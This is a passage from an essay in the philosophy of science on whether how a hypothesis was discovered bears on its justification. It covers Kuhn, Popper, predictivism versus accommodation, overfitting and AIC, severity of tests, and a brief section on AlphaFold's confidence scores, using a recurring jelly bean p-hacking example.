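Thomas Kuhn attacked the separation in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), but his argument is hard to interpret. In a passage that García and Ilcic quote, he wrote that he had grown up with such distinctions but found them "extraordinarily problematic" when he tried to apply them to real episodes in science. He had come to see them as parts of a theory about science that historical evidence could count against. Hoyningen-Huene (2025), in *Pablo Melogno and Thomas Kuhn*, calls Kuhn's early criticism "absolutely enigmatic" and admits that he left the hardest passage out of his 1987 paper because he did not understand it. Hoyningen-Huene later interpreted Kuhn as rejecting three ideas: that discovery and justification are separate phases, that discovery has no structure for logicians to study, and that logic is enough to understand justification.

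Kuhn's example of oxygen shows why he doubted that discovery and justification are separate phases. By the mid-1770s Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley had independently produced the gas, but Priestley did not recognise it as a new one. In 1777 Antoine Lavoisier used it to explain burning, though he thought it was a combination of a "principle of acidity" and caloric, the supposed substance of heat. Kuhn concluded that there was no single moment when oxygen was discovered. The chemists were testing their ideas about the gas while still working out what it was.

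The historian Theodore Arabatzis argues from cases such as the electron that the contexts of discovery and justification are inseparable. In his view, "discovery" implies success. Nobody says that chemists discovered phlogiston, a substance once thought to be released by burning, because it doesn't exist. Anyone who claims a discovery must therefore already have some justification. But Popper used the word more narrowly, and Aufrecht observes that Arabatzis still accepts a distinction between how a hypothesis first arose and its final justification.

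Friedrich Steinle, another historian, gives a more troublesome example. In the eighteenth century Charles Dufay varied his electrical experiments systematically and arrived at the idea that there are two kinds of electricity. The experiments produced the concept as well as the evidence. Steinle thinks people can assess a claim without its history only if they take its concepts for granted. This may be right about Dufay, but it does not help anyone who distrusts the searcher, because the researchers in the jelly bean study took the concept of green for granted.

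These cases refute the version of the distinction in which justification begins when discovery ends. Most defenders don't hold that version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They can agree that scientists invent and test theories at the same time, and still ask whether any particular consideration supports a theory.

Kuhn also argued that logic and data do not settle which theory scientists should accept. When scientists choose between two paradigms (the frameworks of theories, values and model solutions that guide research in a field), they also consider values such as simplicity and coherence. If he is right, logic is not enough for justification. But a reader can judge whether a theory is simple without knowing who thought of it or why. Aufrecht therefore separates the role of values from the relevance of a scientist's thoughts, and argues that Kuhn continued to distinguish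 thought processes from justification.

Kathleen Okruhlik, a feminist philosopher of science, challenges Popper's claim of irrelevance more directly. She argues that scientists can only compare a theory with the available rivals, so if the same bias has shaped them all, even a fair comparison will pick a biased theory. Her example is research on why people differ in spatial ability. Some scientists pointed to hormones before birth and others to how the brain divides work between its two halves, but all assumed that men have more spatial ability and that the reason is biological. Okruhlik does not reject the distinction itself, but she denies that it keeps bias out of science.

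Even so, her argument affects how much confidence the winning theory deserves. A theory that has beaten four rivals is less secure if there was a good fifth that nobody thought of. A defender of Popper can reply that anybody may propose the fifth rival without investigating anyone's prejudices. But until somebody does, readers need to know which theories people considered to judge how secure the winner is, and that is a fact about discovery.

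Paul Feyerabend, in *Against Method* (1975), criticized the separation more sharply than Kuhn did. He argued that if scientists had strictly applied the tests that philosophers assign to justification, they would have rejected many good theories when those theories were new. One was the theory that the earth moves, and Feyerabend claimed that Galileo won support for it partly by clever persuasion. But Galileo may have had good reason to keep working on the theory before he had good reason to believe it.

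### Reasons to work on a hypothesis

Laudan proposed a third context, the context of pursuit, for such cases. Scientists often have to decide whether a hypothesis deserves more of their time long before they can say whether it is true. They may pursue it because it is easy to test, or because it would be important if true. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner similarly distinguishes weak evaluation, which gives reasons to take a hypothesis seriously, from strong evaluation, which gives reasons to accept it as at least approximately true.

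When Robert McLaughlin complained that Laudan had separated discovery from justification too sharply, Laudan replied by pointing to the context of pursuit, in which scientists evaluate ideas from early on. But this context also helps defenders of the separation, because it explains how a scientist can reasonably choose a hypothesis without the choice lending it any support. Someone may spend a month on an idea that has a one in a hundred chance of being true if the possible benefit is large enough, but deciding to do so doesn't make the idea more likely to be true.

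The wish for a significant result may explain why the searcher worked on jelly beans instead of chocolate, and why green jelly beans ended up in the paper, but it is not evidence for or against the claim that green jelly beans cause acne.

Other reasons for pursuing a hypothesis are also reasons to believe it. Suppose the planner chose green because chemists had already shown that a green dye inflames the skin. That finding makes the hypothesis promising and also more likely to be true. In *Heuristic appraisal*, Nickles (2006) discusses whether judgments about how promising an idea is belong to discovery or to justification. They seem to belong to both, at least when they rest on evidence like the chemists'.

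### Support from the way a hypothesis arose

The idea that the way a hypothesis arose can support it used to be common. For Francis Bacon, René Descartes and Isaac Newton, the method of discovery was also the main method of justification, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discovery, logic of* (1998). Bacon told investigators to arrange their observations in tables, evaluate the tables, and refine the results with further experiments. If they followed this procedure, they could rely on its results. Newton thought that propositions deduced from phenomena were more secure than those supported by testing their consequences, the method his Dutch contemporary Christiaan Huygens preferred.

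Laudan calls the two sides "generators" and "consequentialists". The generators rightly objected that different theories can have the same consequences, so a successful test does not rule out a rival nobody has thought of. Laudan gives two reasons why the consequentialists won anyway. First, scientists had begun to propose theories about things nobody could observe. A person can generalise from several gases to the law that all gases expand when heated, but cannot reach a theory of invisible particles in the same way. Second, the generators had wanted certainty, and once people accepted that no method provides it, testing consequences no longer looked second-best. Popper, who judged theories only by testing them, later mocked the older view as "proof by pedigree".

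But giving up on certainty should have helped the generators too. If a successful test can support a theory without proving it, a good method of producing theories might also support those theories without guaranteeing that they are true.

The philosopher Thomas Nickles defends generative justification as a supplement to testing. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "discoverability", scientists justify a claim by showing that they could have derived it from established results. For example, if they know that the green dye inflames skin and that jelly beans contain enough of it, they have some reason to think green jelly beans cause acne before anybody runs the experiment. They would have the same reason even if the researcher had picked green because of a dream. Discoverability is therefore compatible with Popper's claim that a hypothesis's actual history is irrelevant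 to its justification, although he would deny that such reasons make a hypothesis probable.

A track record of successful hunches is harder to reconcile with the separation. If a doctor's hunches about difficult patients have been right nine times in ten, and she has a new one that she cannot explain, most people would give the diagnosis some credence before the laboratory results arrive. A Bayesian might express this as a higher prior probability. The reason for believing the diagnosis is that it came from her, and no one can replace that history with a derivation from established results, because she has no derivation to give.

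Relying on a doctor's hunch is not psychologism, even though a hunch is a psychological event. The support comes from a record of earlier hunches and later diagnoses, rather than from what the doctor felt or what prompted the idea. A stranger could check that record without considering her mind at all. People check thermometers in much the same way, because a method's reliability depends on how its results compare with the world.

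Popper would reject the step from the record to the new hunch because it is inductive, but rejecting it does little to help a patient who needs treatment tonight.

Two further objections don't depend on rejecting induction. The first is that the doctor's record exists only because somebody confirmed her earlier diagnoses, so generative justification depends on testing consequences after all. It does, but those earlier tests support a new, untested diagnosis only if we consider where it came from. The second objection is that any hunch belongs to many classes. The doctor may be excellent on common diseases, poor on rare ones and worse after midnight, so her record depends on which hunches we count. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Reichenbach faced the same difficulty in choosing a class for the hypothesis about green jelly beans. It makes reliability hard to measure,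 but not irrelevant.

The defenders' best response is to accept the record of how a hypothesis was found as evidence and place it in the context of justification, along with everything else an outsider can check. They can then still distinguish how someone found a hypothesis from whether it is justified, but they must give up the claim that the answer to one question never bears on the other.

### Discovery machines

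Reichenbach's 1951 remark that no one could build a "discovery machine" from logical rules looks less convincing now, although the most successful machines learn from examples instead of following rules of logic. AlphaFold, a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks, but nobody can trace a particular prediction back through the model to check whether the steps were sound.

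The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that this does little harm if scientists use such models for discovery. The model suggests where to look, and scientists believe a suggestion only after testing it. Rathkopf disagrees in *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2026), partly because discovery and justification are often intertwined. Duede could accept that they are, as defenders of Popper do. Rathkopf's better argument comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works.

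AlphaFold 3 sometimes invents a compact shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. Its makers could not eliminate these errors, so they added ways of catching them. The system generates many candidate shapes and ranks them, marking down those in which atoms overlap too much. It also gives each part of the chosen shape a confidence score. The makers tested these scores on proteins that were not in the training data and found that low scores picked out the shapeless stretches. Scientists can therefore rely more on some parts of a prediction than on others before they test any of it.

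Rathkopf attributes the reliability to the whole workflow, including the ranking and the scores, and not to the generative model alone, which still makes errors. Such a workflow also requires a lot of prior knowledge about proteins. In a field where little is known, Duede's policy of believing nothing until someone has tested it looks wiser. But that policy covers fewer cases than it seems to. A biologist who skips an experiment because the confidence score is high is using the model for justification, and so is anyone who plans around an AI weather forecast.

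The searcher's procedure is a simple discovery machine that takes in measurements for 20 colours and puts out the colour with the smallest p-value. Anybody can calculate how often the colour it picks will be significant by chance without asking what the searcher hoped to find, so the machine's reliability isn't a matter of psychology either. But the searcher never tested green on new people, whereas AlphaFold's makers checked its confidence scores on proteins that were missing from the training data.

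## Does evidence count for more when it was predicted?

Suppose the searcher gives green jelly beans to a new group of people and again finds more acne. This result would impress most readers more than the original one, even if both had a p-value of 0.009. The searcher picked the hypothesis to fit the original measurements but predicted the new ones. *Accommodation* is the philosophers' term for fitting a hypothesis to evidence. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it.

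Barnes (2008), in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines someone who has inherited a small fortune and must choose between two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why various investments rose and fell over the past five years. One gave his explanation before the five years began, and prices then moved as he predicted, while the other gave hers afterwards. Many people would hire the first adviser.

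If scientists should judge theories in the same way, they need to know how a theory came about before they can say how well the evidence supports it, which would make a fact about discovery part of justification. Barnes uses "biographicalism" for the view that facts about scientists' lives bear on the assessment of their theories, and says that many philosophers reject predictivism because it implies biographicalism. Jarrett Leplin, for example, could not see how a theorist's hopes and intentions could matter so much to a theory's standing. Michael Gardner pointed out that scientists would often have to wait for historians to go through a theorist's papers. Barnes finds this paradoxical, because predictivism seems obvious in the case of the advisers and absurd as a rule for science.

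### The old dispute

In the eighteenth century David Hartley claimed that a subtle fluid in the brain and nerves carries vibrations, and he used this idea to explain sleep, memory, paralysis, sexual desire and much else. His critics replied that anyone willing to make enough adjustments could reconcile many rival theories with the known facts. In 1819 the French Academy judged an essay by Augustin Fresnel defending a wave theory of light. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot in the middle, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

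Herschel and Whewell concluded that scientists may postulate things nobody can observe, provided their hypotheses go on to predict new phenomena. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Whewell thought that a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce also wanted researchers to name the property they were looking for before they examined a sample. In 1883 he gave the example of five poets from a biographical dictionary who had died aged 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. Dividing the difference between the two digits of each age by 3 always leaves a remainder of 1. If about a third of all ages have this property, the probability of all five ages having it is 1/243, or about 0.004, which is smaller than the p-value for green jelly beans.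 But this is no reason to expect the next poet to die at such an age, because there are countless properties like this one, and Peirce found it by searching for something the five ages had in common.

John Stuart Mill disagreed with Whewell. He wrote that successful predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should care about them. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He explained that people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it, and the reason and the data together make a stronger case than the data alone. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first adds nothing to the case.

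On Keynes's view, the planner has a better case than the searcher if the planner chose green because a green dye inflames skin. If the planner chose green on a whim, their cases are equally strong. Keynes can also deal with the dead poets without mentioning the order of events, since nobody has reason to connect poets' deaths with remainders.

### What makes evidence new

Popper and his follower Imre Lakatos used a temporal account of novelty, on which evidence is new if nobody knew about it when the theorist proposed the theory. Mercury's orbit is a difficulty for this account. Astronomers had known for decades that the orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory implies, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right amount. It would be odd to give relativity less credit because astronomers had measured the shift before Einstein proposed the theory.

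In the 1970s the philosophers Elie Zahar and John Worrall proposed use-novelty instead. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not use it to construct the hypothesis, even if it was already known. Mercury's orbit then counts in favour of relativity, provided Einstein did not use it to construct the theory. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily find out whether a theorist used a measurement, although they can look up its date.

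Barnes prefers endorsement novelty. Evidence is endorsement-novel for a scientist who publicly gives a theory a high enough probability without relying on observations of that evidence. Suppose a chemist thinks of a theory while looking at a measurement, but endorses it because of other experiments. The measurement is endorsement-novel even though it is not use-novel. Barnes says this leaves Popper's separation intact, because how the chemist found the theory no longer matters. But her reasons for endorsing it still matter, and they are also facts about a person.

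Predictivists disagree about why novelty matters, whichever kind they choose. *Strong predictivism* holds that prediction is better than accommodation in itself. *Weak predictivism* holds that prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory more credible, as a long queue outside a restaurant is a sign of good food. Once you have eaten there, the queue adds little to what you know.

Some philosophers have gone further and denied that accommodated evidence gives any support. Ronald Giere argued that facts used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it. But suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 700 of them are black. If she then proposes that about 70% of the tickets in the urn are black, the data support her hypothesis very well even though they also suggested it, as Colin Howson pointed out with a similar example. *An Epistemic Advantage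 of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) adds that if a scientist adjusts a well-supported theory to fit one more observation, Giere's view implies that the new version has no support, because it was designed to fit all of the data, even though it fits everything the old one did and more.

Popper held that the origin of a theory is irrelevant, but he is also probably the most famous champion of prediction, and wrote that confirmations should count only if they result from risky predictions. These views are in tension, though he can reconcile them up to a point. Whether a prediction is risky depends on what people would expect without the theory, which anyone can judge. For Popper, a hypothesis is ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and can't be tested independently, and an outsider can also check whether independent tests are possible. But Popper also wanted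 theories to predict phenomena that nobody had yet observed, and the date of an observation is a historical fact that his followers can't exclude from the assessment as easily as a theorist's motives.

### The coin-toss predictor

The best-known argument for weak predictivism uses a coin-tossing example. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, describes one subject, the accommodator, who watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reads back the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another subject, the predictor, writes down all 100 results in advance, with heads for the 100th, and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same claim, supported by the same 99 tosses. Yet people told Maher that they would give heads on the 100th toss a probability of about 1/2 in the accommodator's case and nearly 1 in the predictor's.

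Bayesian arithmetic gives the same answer. Suppose only one person in a trillion has a reliable method of predicting coin tosses, and everyone else guesses. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability 1/2⁹⁹, whereas someone with a reliable method is certain to. The odds that the predictor has a reliable method are then

$$10^{-12}\times 2^{99}\approx 6\times 10^{17}$$

to 1. The accommodator would have read back the right results with or without a reliable method, so the odds in that case remain one in a trillion.

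Maher concludes that Popper was wrong about discovery. Successful predictions give us reason to think that a method of producing hypotheses is reliable, and its reliability gives us reason to believe the hypotheses it produces. The argument is the same as the one about the doctor's record of correct hunches, with the predictor's 99 successes as the record.

Maher adds that the argument fails if we already know that the predictor is guessing, because then 99 successes are just luck and the probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. The philosopher Marc Lange found another exception by changing the results so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. We then trust the accommodator about as much as the predictor. Lange thinks that when the results look random, we suspect that the accommodator's claim is just 100 unrelated statements joined together, in which case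 the truth of 99 is no evidence for the last. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz (2014), in *Introduction*, report that Worrall similarly concludes from the example that the order of events matters less than whether support can spread from one part of a theory to another.

The number of predictors matters too. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, recall a variation by Barnes in which a whole community predicts coin tosses. If the community is large enough, a successful member looks like a lottery winner. If 1,000 people each guess ten tosses, the probability that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%, close to the searcher's 64% chance of finding a significant colour by luck. So if we hear only from the person who succeeded, a correct prediction is open to the same doubt as the searcher's result.

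The philosopher David Harker doubts that Maher's coin example bears on science, because nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin, whereas scientists study phenomena that can be predicted. His objection weakens the analogy, but Maher's argument only requires that we be unsure how reliable a method is, as we usually are with new scientific methods.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

Maher's scientific example is the periodic table. In 1871 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described three undiscovered elements to fill gaps in his arrangement of the known ones. Chemists discovered gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, and all three resembled his descriptions. Maher says chemists were sceptical at first, but after two successes they expected the third. Mendeleev's table already contained 62 elements, so two more could hardly have made such a difference just by adding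 to the evidence. Maher infers that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had predicted them.

Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, think that this account gets the history wrong. Mendeleev had already made the predictions in 1869, in tables with question marks for unknown elements of atomic weight 45, 68 and 70. (Scandium, gallium and germanium turned out to have weights of 44.6, 69.2 and 72.) A German translation of his 1869 paper appeared immediately, which was unusual for Russian science and does not suggest general indifference. Maher and Peter Lipton, who tells the same story, also mention the Davy Medal that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev in 1882, but he shared it with Lothar Meyer, a German chemist who had developed a similar system and was not famous for predicting elements.

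Scerri and Worrall argue that accommodations mattered just as much as predictions, especially the accommodation of argon, which had no place in the periodic table until chemists added a column for it. Douglas and Magnus point out that the new column soon led to successful predictions of neon and other gases. Without those successes, the column would have looked like a trick to save the table. Accommodation and prediction are therefore hard to separate in this case.

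The historian Stephen Brush thinks that chemists gave Mendeleev's predictions extra weight, although he had found no such preference for predictions in several other episodes he examined. Scerri and Worrall reject his reading of the evidence. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler surveyed 492 natural and social scientists and 86 philosophers. Most of the natural scientists and philosophers preferred theories that had predicted unknown phenomena, but social scientists did not share this preference. Neither the survey nor the history can show whether such a preference is justified, since chemists could have been impressed for bad reasons.

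### Fudging

Lipton argues that evidence counts for more when it was predicted, because scientists who do not yet know a result are not tempted to distort their theories to accommodate it. A scientist who already knows the result her theory must produce "does whatever it takes to get it", even if the theory becomes less natural or less unified. For example, when chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, a few proposed that phlogiston, which burning was supposed to release, has negative weight. This fits the measurements, but it is hard to reconcile with everything else people know about weight.

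Lipton uses scientists' motives only as clues to a fault in the theory, so his argument does not make motives part of justification, although it may seem to. Other people can look for the fault in the theory itself. Scerri and Worrall therefore object that suspicion has no place in an objective account of evidence, because experts can examine an accommodation and see whether somebody has fudged it. The defence of Lipton is that scientists are imperfect judges of this, particularly in their own work, which is plausible given how easily writers miss errors in their own drafts. Some defenders of preregistration appeal to predictivism for similar reasons.

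According to Roger White, a theorist whose theory implies the data either designed it to do so, chose it by a method reliably aimed at the truth, or was lucky. If she did not design it to fit the data, its success is evidence that her method was reliable. White compares this to archery, where an arrow in the bull's-eye is evidence of good aim unless somebody painted the target around it.

White calls his view strong predictivism because he thinks prediction would still matter to an observer who had all the evidence and background knowledge that scientists had at the time. That observer would not know exactly how reliable the scientists' instruments and standards of evidence were, and successful predictions would help to show it. But weak predictivists also treat prediction as a sign of reliability, and Dellsén counts White among them. The difference is largely about how much an observer must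 know to count as fully informed.

### Parameters fixed from the evidence

Worrall's mature view does without suspicion. A general theory often leaves some quantity open, called a free parameter, and scientists use data to fill it in. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist can shine the light through two narrow slits and measure the distance between the bright bands on a screen. If the slits are 0.5 mm apart, the screen is 1 m away and the bands are 1.18 mm apart, the wavelength is

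$$\frac{1.18\text{ mm}\times 0.5\text{ mm}}{1000\text{ mm}}=0.00059\text{ mm}$$

The measured fringe spacing fits the wave theory with this wavelength, but a different spacing would have fitted it with a different wavelength. Worrall concludes that the spacing supports the specific theory, which includes the wavelength, only if there are independent reasons to accept the wave theory, and that it doesn't support the wave theory itself. If the physicist moves the slits to 0.25 mm apart, the specific theory implies a fringe spacing of 2.36 mm. She has nothing left to adjust, so measuring that spacing would support both theories.

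Worrall asks whether scientists *needed* the evidence to construct the theory, which is a matter of logic. Schindler notices that Worrall also writes as if it matters whether they actually used the evidence, which is a matter of history, and that the two criteria conflict.

The historical and logical versions can disagree about the green jelly beans. "Some colour of jelly bean causes acne" is a general theory that leaves the colour open, and the searcher used the data to fill in green. On either version, the data therefore support the searcher's hypothesis only if there is an independent reason to think that some colour causes acne. But if the planner chose green because of what chemists knew about the dye, only the planner's evidence is novel on the historical version. On the logical version, the evidence is as good for the searcher as for the planner, even if the searcher had never heard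 of the dye, because the chemists' finding means that green could have been chosen without the acne data.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Because measurements contain random errors, a curve drawn through every point on a graph fits the errors as well as the underlying pattern. New measurements will have different errors, so the curve will tend to predict them badly.

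The Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC, is a formula for balancing fit against complexity. Its inputs are the number of adjustable parameters in a model, *k*, and the log-likelihood, log *L*, which is the natural logarithm of the likelihood of the model's best-fitting version. The score is

$$\text{AIC}=2k-2\log L$$

and a lower score is better. Suppose a straight line has three parameters (its slope, its height and the amount of random scatter around it) and a log-likelihood of −40. Its score is 6 + 80 = 86. A flexible curve with 11 parameters fits the same data better, with a log-likelihood of −35, but its score is 22 + 70 = 92. So although the curve makes the data about 148 times as probable as the line does, we should expect it to predict new data worse.

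The reason is that parameters improve the fit even when they correspond to nothing real. In large samples, an unnecessary parameter raises the log-likelihood of the old data by about half a unit on average, because it fits the errors in those data, and it lowers the log-likelihood of new data by about the same amount. The formula corrects for both effects by subtracting a whole unit per parameter before multiplying by −2. The curve's eight extra parameters were worth including only if they raised the log-likelihood by more than 8, and they raised it by 5.

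We can calculate this penalty without knowing anyone's motives. The curve scores 92 whether its inventor wanted a publication, preferred a curve to a straight line or let a computer choose.

Hitchcock and Sober compare two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor bases her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator uses all of the data to build hers. If both propose the same theory, or if we can calculate a score for each theory, it doesn't matter how they arrived at them. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists constructed them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit the data she started with. This is a weak form of predictivism because it applies only to people who cannot inspect the theories.

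However, the penalty works only if the parameters are counted honestly. Annie could take the 11-parameter curve, treat ten of its parameters as constants set to their best-fitting values, and claim that the model has only one parameter. Its score would be 2 + 70 = 72, which easily beats the line's. Philosophers call this the sub-family problem, and *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* attributes it to the ad hoc use of such criteria. Douglas and Magnus say that no formal rule determines when a scientist may fix a value in advance. A well-established theory might justify fixing a value, but the value being the best fit to the data does not.

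The searcher's procedure has the same fault. A model in which only green jelly beans affect acne has one adjustable effect, so its AIC penalty is the same for the searcher and the planner. But the searcher began with 20 possible effects and set 19 of them to zero after looking at the results. A reader has to know that to count the parameters properly. It is a fact about how the searcher arrived at the hypothesis, though still not about what the searcher wanted.

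Counting parameters is also not always a good way to detect overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses models that fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, which is surprising only to someone who expects simpler models to predict better. *Model Selection* argues that no universal principle favours simplicity, and that scientists who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts about the particular case.

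### The case against prediction

Howson, like Keynes, thinks that predictivists have mistaken a difference in prior probability for a difference in support. Suppose two general theories each have a prior probability of 0.2. One implies the evidence without any adjustment. The other has a free parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which fits the evidence. With that value filled in, the adjusted theory has a prior probability of 0.02. Both this adjusted theory and the unadjusted one imply the evidence, so the evidence multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The theory that predicted the evidence is therefore still ten times as probable, regardless of when either theory was proposed.

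Robin Collins argues that if we already know how a theory is put together and how it relates to its data, learning that it predicted the data should not make us more confident in it. But he accepts that if we don't know these things, we can learn something about them from the successful prediction. He therefore rejects strong predictivism but allows the weak kind. Douglas and Magnus reply that working scientists never have such complete knowledge. They think prediction is useful because it gives some assurance about several things at once, including overfitting, how fruitful an explanation is and how far to trust a scientist's background assumptions.

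A successful prediction gives only some assurance that a hypothesis is right. Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the sun, predicted a planet at 19.6 times the earth's distance, and astronomers then found Uranus at 19.2. The formula also predicted the location of the asteroid belt correctly. But it put the next planet at 38.8, and Neptune is at about 30. Nobody had a theory of why the formula should work, and its successes now look like luck.

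Peter Achinstein argued in 1994 that neither prediction nor accommodation is better in general, because the strength of evidence depends on how researchers selected it. If a doctor predicts that a drug will work and then tries it only on patients who are already recovering, her successful prediction is very weak evidence. Old hospital records covering every patient might be much better evidence, even if she thought of the hypothesis while reading them. Mayo also rejects use-novelty as the standard, and judges evidence by how well the test could have exposed an error.

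Dellsén goes further than these critics and argues that accommodation has its own advantage. A scientist who has announced a prediction has a reason to fake or tamper with data that do not fit it, while a scientist who has no hypothesis yet can choose one that fits. Other things equal, accommodated data are therefore more likely to be genuine. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.2 if they are not. A reader who is 99% sure the data are accurate should give the hypothesis a probability of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794, and a reader who is 95% sure should give it 0.77.

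The risk that scientists will tamper with data is real. In a meta-analysis that Dellsén cites, about 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. The statistician Ronald Fisher suspected that somebody had falsified Gregor Mendel's results on peas, because they agreed too well with the predictions of Mendel's theory. But Dellsén underestimates how much accommodation can also tempt scientists to tamper with data. A scientist without a hypothesis may still want a significant result. If the data fit only "no colour has any effect", changing the hypothesis will not produce one, but removing an outlier might.

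Dellsén thinks that in most cases prediction and accommodation each have advantages, with no obvious way to tell which matter more. Weak predictivism is compatible with this, since it is only the claim that prediction is a sign of other merits when we cannot check for them directly. Strong predictivism is much harder to defend, because once a reader knows the reasons for a hypothesis, its free parameters and how the researchers selected the data, it is hard to see what the order of events could add.

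Even when a hypothesis really was predicted, readers need to know how the result was selected. Suppose 20 planners each choose a different colour of jelly bean, register a prediction that it causes acne, and run one test. If no colour has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one planner will get a significant result, the same as for the searcher. If only the planner who chose green gets one, and a journal prints only that paper, its readers will see a hypothesis that came before the data, an honest researcher and a p-value below 0.05, but they will still need to know about the other 19 tests.

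## When is a test severe, and do the tester's motives matter?

Popper says that evidence supports a theory only if it results from "genuine or sincere attempts to refute" the theory. This is close to asking whether a researcher testing green jelly beans was really trying to find out if they are harmless or only trying to get a significant result. Yet Popper's separation of discovery from justification seems to rule that question out, because it is about the researcher's state of mind.

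### Popper's demand for sincerity

Popper traced this demand to his experiences in Vienna in 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler's experience was now thousand-and-one-fold.

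Popper thought that Adler's theory could explain any human behavior. If a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, he might feel inferior and need to prove that he dares to commit a crime. If another man gives his life trying to save the child, he might also feel inferior, and need to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits both men, observing what either does doesn't test it. Popper concluded that people can find confirmations of nearly any theory if they look for them, and that confirmations should count only when they come from a serious attempt to show that the theory is false.

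In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper makes the same point about the theory that all swans are white. Logically, the theory says that everything is either white or not a swan. A red shoe fits it as well as a white swan does, but collecting shoes doesn't test it. If people have good reason to think that the bird on a certain pond is a black swan, and they look and find a black cormorant, Popper says this may support the theory, because they had expected the theory to fail. Other black cormorants usually don't support it.

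Popper admits that sincerity is "not the kind of thing that lends itself to logical analysis". Two astronomers can take identical photographs, one hoping to refute a theory and the other to confirm it. If sincerity is a state of mind, like these hopes, it belongs to World 2. This is awkward for Popper, who has said that World 2 has no place in assessing theories.

Rubin (2025) discusses Popper's answer to this in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*. Popper said that by sincerity he meant a methodological rule that scientists should design tests their theories could easily fail, rather than a psychological state. People can follow this rule whatever they hope for, just as a referee who supports one of the teams can still apply the offside rule. Popper added that scientists do not need to be subjectively sincere, because their colleagues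 will supply the criticism.

Popper proposed replacing sincerity with two conditions that other people can check. The first is that the evidence should be improbable given background knowledge, with a probability well below 1/2. Background knowledge is whatever scientists accept for the purposes of the test, including its starting conditions and the theories they are not questioning. A soothsayer's prediction that a young woman will soon meet an interesting young man fails this condition, because she probably will whether or not the soothsayer has special powers.

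The discovery of Neptune shows that the severity of a test depends on how the evidence is described. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and Johann Galle found it there. James Challis had already seen Neptune near the calculated position, but he did not notice that it was moving and took it for a star. He had no reason to be impressed, because an uncharted faint star in that part of the sky was quite probable anyway, whereas an uncharted planet there was extremely improbable unless the calculation was right.

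Popper's other condition is that the test should be crucial, meaning that the theory's prediction conflicts with that of an important rival that scientists already accept. His favourite example is the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory implied about twice as much bending as Newton's.

These conditions deal well with Adler and the soothsayer, and applying them doesn't require asking about anyone's feelings. But they can be unfair to later hypotheses. Mayo (2018), in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, reports that Popper told her in a letter that a severe test requires a result no existing hypothesis had predicted. Worrall objected that this gives all the credit to whichever hypothesis came first. A second theory that predicts the same result cannot pass a severe test on that basis, even if it is the better theory.

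The two conditions also do not exclude the searcher, whose result meets both. Most people accept that jelly beans have no effect on the skin, and if that is true, a difference as large as the one the searcher found is improbable. Rubin accepts that the conditions allow such cases. He holds that even a hypothesis that a researcher cherry-picked because the data favoured it can have undergone a sincere test in Popper's sense, as long as other researchers agree that the evidence was improbable and the rival was a serious one.

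Peirce's pattern in the ages of five dead poets seems to meet the conditions too, since nobody would have expected it. Popper's substitutes exclude predictions too vague to fail, but the searcher went wrong by trying many precise predictions and keeping the one that succeeded.

### Popper's measure of severity

Popper also proposed a way to measure severity. Writing p(x, y) for the probability of x given y, he defines the severity of a test as

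$$\frac{p(e,hb)}{p(e,b)}$$

Here h is the hypothesis, e is a statement of the evidence, b is the background knowledge, and hb is h and b together. The top of the fraction is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is its probability given the background knowledge alone.

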